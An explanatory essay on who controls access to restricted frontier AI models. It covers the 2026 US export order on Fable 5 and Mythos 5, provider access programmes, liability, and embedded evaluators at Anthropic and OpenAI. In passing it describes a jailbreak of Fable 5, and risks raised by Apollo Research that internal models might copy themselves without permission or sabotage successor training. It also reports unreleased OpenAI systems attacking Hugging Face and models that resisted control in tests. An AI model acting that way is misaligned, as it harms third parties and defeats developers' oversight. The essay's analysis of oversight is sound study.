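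Government red teams, which attack their own side's systems to test them, can still apply for Red Team Access if they name their leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test. The NSA was using Mythos Preview in April, before these rules existed, even though the Defense Department, which oversees the agency, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". A foreign intelligence contractor could fairly ask why its work is treated as more suspect than the NSA's.

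Anthropic's description of the programme no longer lists these reasons. Applicants cannot tell whether Anthropic has dropped them or only stopped publishing them. A firm in a country that Anthropic considers risky could spend weeks collecting certificates and references for an application that had no chance of succeeding.

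## Should governments decide who gets access?

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline worldwide. The government withdrew the order 18 days later, but officials still help decide who gets some restricted models. A law with clear criteria would probably work better than orders like this one or leaving everything to the companies. But the most detailed proposal for such a law comes from Anthropic's chief executive, and critics suspect the company of wanting rules that suit it.

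### Eighteen days offline

Three days after the two models were released, Anthropic received the order in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. In a statement that day, Anthropic said the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

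Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so organisations that still had Mythos Preview could presumably keep using it. Those that had moved to Mythos 5 lost access to that model. They included the NSA, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), so an order meant to protect national security took a security tool away from a US intelligence agency.

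On June 26, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that this covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On June 30, Commerce withdrew the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Many of Anthropic's foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5.

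| | June 12 to 26 | June 26 to 30 | From July 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, all users | Offline | Offline | Restored worldwide |
| Mythos 5, approved US organisations | Offline | Anthropic begins restoring access | Available |
| Mythos 5, other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones | Offline | Offline | Anthropic still discussing access with the US government |

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those that had to wait for access. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists it among the organisations that lost access on June 12, but also reports that it was still negotiating for access days earlier. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic had made an offer but the two sides had not agreed terms. ENISA therefore probably lost the prospect of access rather than a model it was already using. According to Techzine's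 *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, ENISA began testing Mythos 5 around September but did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

### Why did the government act?

The main official explanation is in Lutnick's letter. Freifeld and Shepardson reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. In the letter, Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger.

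In public, the administration's side talked mostly about the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found in Fable 5. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, wrote that the government had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He said the jailbreak was serious enough to make a cyberweapon work. An unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Fox Business also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock all of Mythos's cyber abilities through Fable 5.

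Anthropic described a much smaller problem, saying the bypass essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In later tests, it found that weaker models could do the same work. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix anything.

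Both accounts of the phone calls could be mostly true. Anthropic may have refused to withdraw the model but been willing to repair it, and Bove, citing Politico, writes that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. Anthropic has the stronger public case about the danger because it named the other models that could perform the same tasks. Sacks and the unnamed officials described a more serious threat but did not support that claim with comparable tests.

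Officials may have had secret evidence. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that the White House was worried about Chinese access to Mythos, although it was unclear which organisation had used the model or how. Chinese access would fit the letter's reference to foreign military intelligence better than the jailbreak does. It would be a reason to investigate how Anthropic protected Mythos, but it doesn't explain why a Canadian teacher lost access to Fable.

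The Defense Department had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and Sacks denied that it was connected to the earlier dispute. Two weeks later, the administration asked OpenAI to limit a new model, which suggests that officials weren't only trying to punish Anthropic. Still, the order followed no published criteria, so outsiders had little way to tell whether it was motivated by security or retaliation.

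### Is using a model an export?

Commerce relied on export control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. It sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to any foreign national anywhere.

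The regulation Commerce cited is much narrower. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it concerns military-intelligence uses by people from specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Commerce did not say in the letter which of those uses Fable or Mythos made possible. Commerce also cited a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that Commerce had never used that power before.

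Lawyers disagreed most about whether a foreigner who uses a model receives an export. Giving a foreigner the weights probably counts, even inside the United States, because handing over controlled technology there can be a "deemed export" to the person's home country. But a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and someone who types a question into Fable gets only an answer. Harvard Law Review notes that the Commerce Department has traditionally classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department also said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing about how the technology works.

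Commerce could reply that users can extract the technology through distillation. According to the essay, this argument is doubtful because the rules already exempt a similar case. Programmers write source code, which a machine converts into object code that a computer can run. An engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct source code from object code, yet showing object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. It would be odd to treat a model's answers more strictly than object code.

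In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers a better argument for the government. He suggests that some answers could themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. Users clearly do receive the answers, but this argument would justify blocking only the dangerous ones. A ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters couldn't block them. Rozenshtein also points out that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it.

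Some lawyers were more sympathetic to the order. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes one reading under which officials were right to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. That is a sensible way to handle an emergency, but it doesn't show that using a model is an export.

The order also created work for Anthropic's customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find out whether foreign employees could reach the models, even indirectly through other tools. An Indian engineer in Texas on a temporary visa, for instance, might use an American employer's internal software that automatically sends code to Fable 5. For many companies, switching to another model would have been easier than checking everyone's nationality.

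On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process required by law for emerging technologies, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. On June 23, the company Legion Legaltech sued the government. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which ended the emergency but left the legal question open.

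### The government's role since June

In his June 26 letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements again "should circumstances change", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. By June 30, Anthropic had promised to give government partners earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It had also promised to tell the government about serious jailbreaks, share threat reports before publishing them, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

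These promises are voluntary, as is the framework in President Trump's executive order of June 2, which lets the government see some frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. But a company will find it harder to refuse a government that has just forced its best product off the market in an evening. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had told Anthropic the Fable 5 release was the first test of the order.

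Cooperation didn't protect the company, either. A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld and Shepardson that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If so, the government changed its mind within three days.

There is good evidence that in late June officials influenced who got access to new models and when. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, at the administration's request. OpenAI said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default, but accepted this one as the best route to a wider release. The Commerce Department also approved the organisations that first regained access to Mythos 5.

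The evidence for earlier government influence is weaker. Anthropic says it worked closely with several US agencies from about April while they developed the executive order. This shows that officials and the company were in regular contact, but not that officials chose Project Glasswing's members.

The government's influence over Mythos 5 continued after the controls ended. Techzine reports that at first only approved American organisations could use the model. A foreign partner could therefore be waiting for American officials even though no export rule blocked its access.

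Officials also help review applications for Specialized Access, Anthropic's highest tier for cybersecurity work. This is reasonable because they may know about threats to a power grid that Anthropic doesn't. But an electricity company might hesitate to describe its weaknesses to another country's government. A rejected applicant may also struggle to find out whether Anthropic or the government objected.

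### Depending on another country's permission

Foreign governments spent the spring asking Anthropic for access to Mythos. In June they found that they also needed permission from the US government. The Next Web reported, without naming a source, that the British prime minister's office asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". EU officials opened their own talks with the White House.

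French politicians reacted angrily. Gabriel Attal, a former prime minister, said that "the AI wars have started", and the left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon talked about a digital colony of the United States, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A European Commission spokesperson was calmer, but said the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology.

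A commentary published by IAPP also criticised the order for sorting people by nationality instead of by the threat they posed. The order left an American cybercriminal alone but locked out a French security team protecting a power station. Nationality does matter somewhat, since the United States can investigate people at home more easily than people abroad, and a foreign government can order its citizens to spy. But these are reasons to look more closely at some foreign users, and Commerce could have exempted known defenders in allied countries from the start. It took two weeks to produce a list of exempt defenders, which included only American organisations.

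Europe could respond by developing its own models. French leaders called for faster support for Mistral, the EU's leading AI developer. Developing its own models would give Europe the most independence, but it is slow and expensive, and a European model a year behind would be little help against attackers with better ones.

The EU could also use its own laws to get access. In May, IAPP quoted the Commission as saying that once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August, it would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed". The EU can pressure Anthropic because the company wants to sell there. But this would not have helped in June, when the US government was forbidding Anthropic to give access to foreigners, because Anthropic could not have obeyed conflicting orders from both governments.

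The Commission and ENISA are also planning a more cooperative arrangement, with structured access to advanced models and a secure platform for testing them, which they want ready by the end of 2026. This should address one reasonable American concern, that a powerful model might leak through a badly protected foreign agency. American officials could still refuse access, but they would have less reason to do so.

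Using several suppliers helps when one company is slow or unwilling. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber before it got Mythos 5. But both companies are American, so the US government could cut off access to both models.

Switching to a Chinese provider would create a similar dependence. In October 2026, China proposed controls on deploying restricted models abroad, so a foreign customer could need Beijing's permission instead of Washington's. Open-weight models are safer in this respect because no government can remove a file that a company has already downloaded. A country that relied on one could still lose access to future versions and would have to provide its own hardware and safeguards.

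### Companies, officials or a law?

One option is to let companies decide. They know their models best and can change a filter or suspend a customer quickly. In June, Anthropic would have kept Fable 5 online while it dealt with Amazon's bypass, and on the public evidence that would have been better. But Anthropic had just released the model and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong interest in concluding that the danger was small. Another company could reach the same conclusion about a jailbreak that really did help people attack hospitals.

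Officials could instead decide case by case, as they did in June. They can use secret intelligence, and they don't earn money from the model. But their decisions are hard to predict, which is a problem for people who depend on the models. A hospital that uses Mythos to repair its systems, for example, needs to know whether it will still have the model next week. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the American approach volatile.

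A third option is a law that sets out when the government may intervene. Amodei proposed one in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, days before the June order. He compared powerful AI models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly. Regulators can ground an unsafe aeroplane, and he wants them to have a similar power over AI models.

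Under his proposal, developers would have to submit models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power to an independent tester. The tester would assess four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. It could use this power only for the four risks, and the law would have to protect companies against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Developers would also have to protect their weights against theft and report safety incidents promptly.

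Anthropic used the same standard to criticise the June order. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The company was defending its own product, but it had asked for this kind of law before the order.

Some critics believe such rules would mainly protect Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks has long accused the company of regulatory capture, saying it spreads fear about AI to get regulation that benefits it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Amodei's essay would renew accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

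The economic argument behind this accusation is sound. Suppose testing and audits cost $20 million for each model. That would add 0.2% to the budget of a company spending $10 billion to develop a model, but 20% to the budget of one spending $100 million. Anthropic could afford the tests more easily than a new competitor, and it already does much of the work they would require.

A high threshold for computing power would exempt most small developers, but it would also miss any dangerous model trained below it, which becomes more likely as training methods improve. Lawmakers could reduce this conflict by testing smaller models only for the abilities that worry them most and funding those tests with fees on the largest companies. If Anthropic opposed such fees, its critics would have a much stronger case.

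Amodei's proposal covers whether a company may release a model, but has little on who should get one that is too dangerous to release to everyone. A law could also set minimum rules for restricted access, such as published criteria, a deadline for decisions, and equal treatment for applicants from allied countries that meet the same security standards. Without such rules, if a model failed the test for general release, the company and a few officials would still choose its users in private.

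The government would also need a way to act quickly. If Amazon had found a universal jailbreak that criminals were already using against power stations, nobody should have waited weeks for a full report. The law could let officials suspend a model for a few days, provided they gave the company their evidence and an independent tester checked it before any extension. In June, a tester could have run Amazon's prompts on Fable 5 and on models still on sale. If Anthropic's comparison was right, the tester would soon have confirmed it, and Fable 5 might have been back within a week.

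Any law should include such a comparison, and regulators should repeat it as rival models improve, because an American law cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing its model's weights. At the time of the June controls, few other models could match Mythos 5 at writing exploits, so Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, exaggerated when he told Nextgov that the controls restricted only organisations that "desperately need to test their systems and code".

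## Who holds providers to account for their access decisions?

Providers mostly answer to themselves. A security tester whom Anthropic turns down can reapply but cannot appeal to anyone outside the company. If an approved user attacks a hospital with the model's help, the hospital can sue, but it is unclear whether the AI company would have to pay. Outside evaluators have recently started to examine models that only Anthropic or OpenAI can use, but the companies limit what evaluators see and can remove evidence from the evaluators' reports.

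### What can a rejected applicant do?

Anthropic publishes detailed criteria for its Cyber Verification Program, so a testing firm can work out in advance which certificates and references it needs. It says much less about what happens after a refusal. According to Anthropic, applicants get an email with a decision or a request for more information, and those it refuses keep their access to the public models and can reapply after seven days. Anthropic does not promise to give reasons, and its programme description mentions no appeal to a second reviewer.

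Anthropic recommends reapplying if something has changed or the applicant has stronger evidence. That helps applicants who know what was missing, but others have to guess. Applicants can download a copy of their application but can't correct mistakes after submitting it.

Anthropic has a good reason not to explain every refusal in detail. A criminal who learns that a forged client reference failed because of a wrong phone number will correct the number. But Anthropic could give the general reason for a refusal, such as unproven identity, too little experience or weak security controls. An honest firm would then know whether another certificate could help, and a fraudster would learn little.

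Losing access can do more damage than being refused it, because a business may already depend on the model. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. That condition gives customers some protection, but Anthropic also decides whether it has been met. If Anthropic mistakes an authorised test for an attack, a firm could lose its main tool halfway through a client's contract. Anthropic needs to be able to suspend an account at once, because a thief may be using it, but it could still have someone who was not involved in the decision review the suspension the next day.

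Outsiders can't tell how often Anthropic gets these decisions wrong, because its description of the programme doesn't give the number of applications, approvals or refusals. Much of what the public hears comes from successful applicants such as ArmorCode, because rejected firms have little reason to speak up.

Suppose Anthropic approved 80% of the American firms that applied and 40% of the Indian ones (these figures are invented). The Indian firms might have had fewer of the certificates that Anthropic recognises, or Anthropic's reviewers might have treated them more harshly. An independent reviewer could not tell which from the percentages alone, but could use them to decide which applications to examine.

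### Who is responsible when an approved user does harm?

Suppose a tester at an approved firm uses Mythos to break into a hospital and steal patient records. The tester has committed a crime, whatever tool they used. It is harder to say whether the firm or Anthropic should also pay for the damage.

Anthropic's rules put much of the responsibility on the firm. To get Red Team Access, the firm had to confirm that it ran background checks and controlled its staff's devices. It may add only people from the team named in its application, and each must meet the security requirements. If it serves clients, a named company officer must sign off on the service. These promises make it easier to show who failed. For example, a firm that never ran the background checks can't blame Anthropic for trusting its word. OpenAI's terms for biology go further by also requiring the institution to cover certain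 legal costs.

The hospital is not a party to these agreements. Anthropic can remove the firm from the programme, but the hospital would have to sue under general law to get compensation.

In the United States, the hospital would probably claim negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Courts are often reluctant to hold a seller responsible for a customer's deliberate crime unless the seller should have foreseen it. Anthropic could hardly call this crime unforeseeable, because it restricted Mythos to prevent such attacks. But it could point to its checks as evidence of reasonable care. It could also argue that the tester would have succeeded with an open-weight model, a defence that gets stronger as those models improve. The hospital might instead claim that Mythos was a defective product, but American courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

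Courts should be careful about using a company's own warnings against it. If those warnings counted heavily, developers would have a reason to say less about what their models can do.

European law is somewhat clearer, because the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly covers software. Only individuals can claim under it, so an injured patient could sue but the hospital could not. The patient would also have to show that the model was defective, which is difficult if it did what an approved tester asked. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove.

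Any of these claims would need evidence of what the tester typed. Anthropic normally keeps prompts and answers for 30 days, but companies can take months to notice a break-in. A hospital that discovers the theft after 60 days may find the records gone, unless Anthropic had already started an investigation. If the suspect's employer uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the employer holds the records in its own cloud storage. Anthropic could require firms with Red Team Access to preserve their records for a year. This would affect few people, because each firm can have at most 75 approved users and other customers would keep the shorter period.

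### Keeping a model inside the company

A company that keeps a model to itself prevents customers from misusing it, but the company's own use can also be dangerous. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, made this argument in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). AI companies have a strong incentive to use their best systems internally first, above all to speed up AI research. Those systems then help build better ones, and outsiders may not notice because nothing has been released.

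Apollo's report described two main dangers. An AI system with the wrong goals could do serious damage from inside the company, where it may have access to code, computing power and the training of later models. Even if the system did what its developers wanted, the few people who controlled it could use abilities nobody else had to dominate markets or, in the extreme case, undermine democratic government. Apollo therefore wanted companies to set rules for internal use and tell governments about their most capable internal systems.

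Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives more specific examples of the first danger. A model might start running copies of itself inside the company without permission, or sabotage the training of its successor. Outsiders have usually tested a model shortly before its public release, which is too late to catch either. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use, and a test of the finished model can't measure those.

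This summer, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Unreleased models were responsible, so withholding them from the public did not protect Hugging Face. Apollo Research notes that the problem arose much earlier in development than the point at which models are usually tested.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. The sources were anonymous, and outsiders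 can't check what they said about the tests, but neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI said it had new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Staff were also debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only inside the companies. Customers would buy products and results instead of access to the models. This would make misuse by customers much harder, as it already does with Claude Security, which gives businesses a list of flaws. But if every frontier model worked this way, a handful of companies would decide which scientific and commercial problems the best AI worked on. Mills gives the early example of an Anthropic mathematician who used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Mathematicians outside the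 company could not have used the same model on their own problems.

The gap also grows if progress inside the company speeds up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or three times. At twice the earlier pace, a six-month delay leaves the public as far behind as a one-year delay would have before. Anthropic's November pause on general releases could widen the gap, although the company is also delaying its next large training run.

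### METR's work at Anthropic

Since October, six METR employees have had company equipment, desks and access to internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's reports. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets. It therefore shows this information to evaluators, who tell the public what they conclude.

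Two reports that METR published on November 5 show how this can work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, mostly before the October announcement, doing work equivalent to about two and a half full-time jobs. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

This access revealed a difference between what Anthropic had told the public and what it believed. Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would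 have told readers more. The public sentence was accurate as a central estimate, but it sounded more reassuring than the private report.

METR also questioned one of Anthropic's judgements about its own models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

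Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, however. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may well be true, and slowing competitors may make the world safer, but it also protects Anthropic's lead.

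Redactions are a bigger problem in METR's assessments than in an ordinary financial audit. Accountants apply established rules, so readers know roughly what a clean audit means without seeing the receipts. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies also rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Other researchers therefore need to see the evidence to judge METR's conclusions, but so far they mostly have to trust METR.

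Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued before the programme began that METR could not do this job. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compared this with financial auditing, where someone who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to step aside. Gyges also thought METR had too few people, and pointed out that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR.

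METR's November findings suggest that Gyges was too pessimistic, since a captured evaluator probably wouldn't have criticised the wording of the risk report. But the point about authority still holds. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks can't make their supervisors leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but the programme OpenAI announced on November 16 gives them considerably less. The table combines details from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

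| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees say |
| METR | Bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | First phase covers only OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) |
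| Transluce (six weeks from early December) | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

The most important limit here is on what Transluce can publish. Its staff will study at least one model that only OpenAI can use, but they can publish only findings about released models. Outsiders who cannot test the internal model will therefore learn nothing about it from Transluce's published work. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than giving them only to the managers who run the training, but the committee is still part of the organisation under review.

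Other terms protect the assessors' independence. Transluce accepts no payment and controls what its report says, apart from the restrictions. It will publish what extra access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. These rights let readers see where information is missing.

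Critics told NPR that the scopes were too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, who can tell an outsider what to look for, and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, which may deter someone who is worried about their manager. OpenAI replied that no standards for such programmes exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

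Mowshowitz, the commentator who writes as thezvi, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise. His view seems fair, since Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027.

OpenAI and Anthropic could also have outsiders assess their internal models at regular intervals, an idea from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored them. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release anything. This suits internal models better than pre-launch testing, because they may never be launched. The companies still approved which private information METR could disclose.

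METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire have not described any assessments that cover how providers decide which customers to approve. Their assessors might find that a model is deceiving OpenAI, for example, but they would not find out if Anthropic had wrongly rejected a testing firm in Brazil.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers that train the largest models. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. They must also publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model. Making a model available to others counts as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or test it, so releasing a model only to selected customers, as happened with Mythos, seems to count.

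California's law does not require developers to publish a report on a model they keep inside the company, but large developers regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers. This could matter a great deal for internal models, because employees may be the only people who know about a problem. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is a small sum for companies of this size.

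SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Theft from one hospital by an approved tester would fall far below that threshold. The law also sets no rules for whom a company must accept as a customer and gives rejected applicants no right to an explanation.

The EU AI Act applies once a company places a general-purpose model on the European market. This includes supplying it for use in the course of business, whether or not the customer pays, so a company can't avoid the rules by offering a model to only a few European customers. If the model poses systemic risks, the developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict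 or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

It is less clear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The Act excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble adds that the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act therefore probably covers an otherwise private model if the company uses it to run a security scanner sold to Europeans, but probably not if the company uses it only to design its next model, which is the use that worried Apollo most.

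The table compares these checks by four requirements for a fair and accountable decision.

| | Published criteria | Reasons | Independent review | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's decisions on cybersecurity applicants | Yes, in detail | Not promised | No | No totals |
| METR at Anthropic | Partly, since Anthropic sets its own risk thresholds | Yes, but much of the evidence is missing | Yes, while Anthropic allows it | Yes, with redactions |
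| OpenAI's assessors | Partly, in the published scopes | Assessors can explain their findings, within limits | Yes, within limits OpenAI sets | Partly, and not on internal-only models for Transluce |
| SB 53 | Companies write their own | Yes for releases, but not for refused customers | Not required | Yes for releases, but not for internal-use summaries |
| EU AI Act | Legal duties, but no rules on choosing customers | To regulators, but not to refused customers | The Commission can investigate | Limited, because regulators must protect confidential information |

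Accountability is weakest in the first row, although reviewing refusals would be much easier than assessing an advanced AI system. A reviewer would need to read an application and decide whether Anthropic had followed its own rules.

### When the judge also sells access

Anthropic and OpenAI each judge how dangerous their own models are, decide who may use them and earn money from the customers they accept. This conflict of interest could bias their judgement in either direction. A company that plays down a danger can sell to more people, while one that exaggerates it gets publicity and makes its approval more valuable. Outsiders therefore can't assume that every claim errs in the same direction. In April, Anthropic's claims about finding flaws went further than the independent evidence, but in August its public statement about faster research sounded milder than its private one.

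Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. Anthropic is now a public company, so it also has shareholders who want it to grow.

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive companies towards lower standards, but thinks a reputation for responsibility can counteract this. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This may work for practices that candidates can see from outside, but few people know enough to complain about a tester's unexplained rejection or the evidence that Anthropic removed from a METR report, so it will do little in those cases.

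An outside panel could hear appeals from rejected applicants at little expense. If the leading companies together refused 2,000 applications a year, one applicant in ten asked for a review, and each review took half a working day, the reviews would take 100 working days, less than half of one person's year. The panel could examine confidential evidence, order a company to reconsider, and publish the number of refusals by country, tier and general reason. It should not be able to force a company to admit someone, because the company may have threat intelligence it can't share. All the companies should pay for the panel through a fixed fee, so that none can cut the panel's budget after losing a case.
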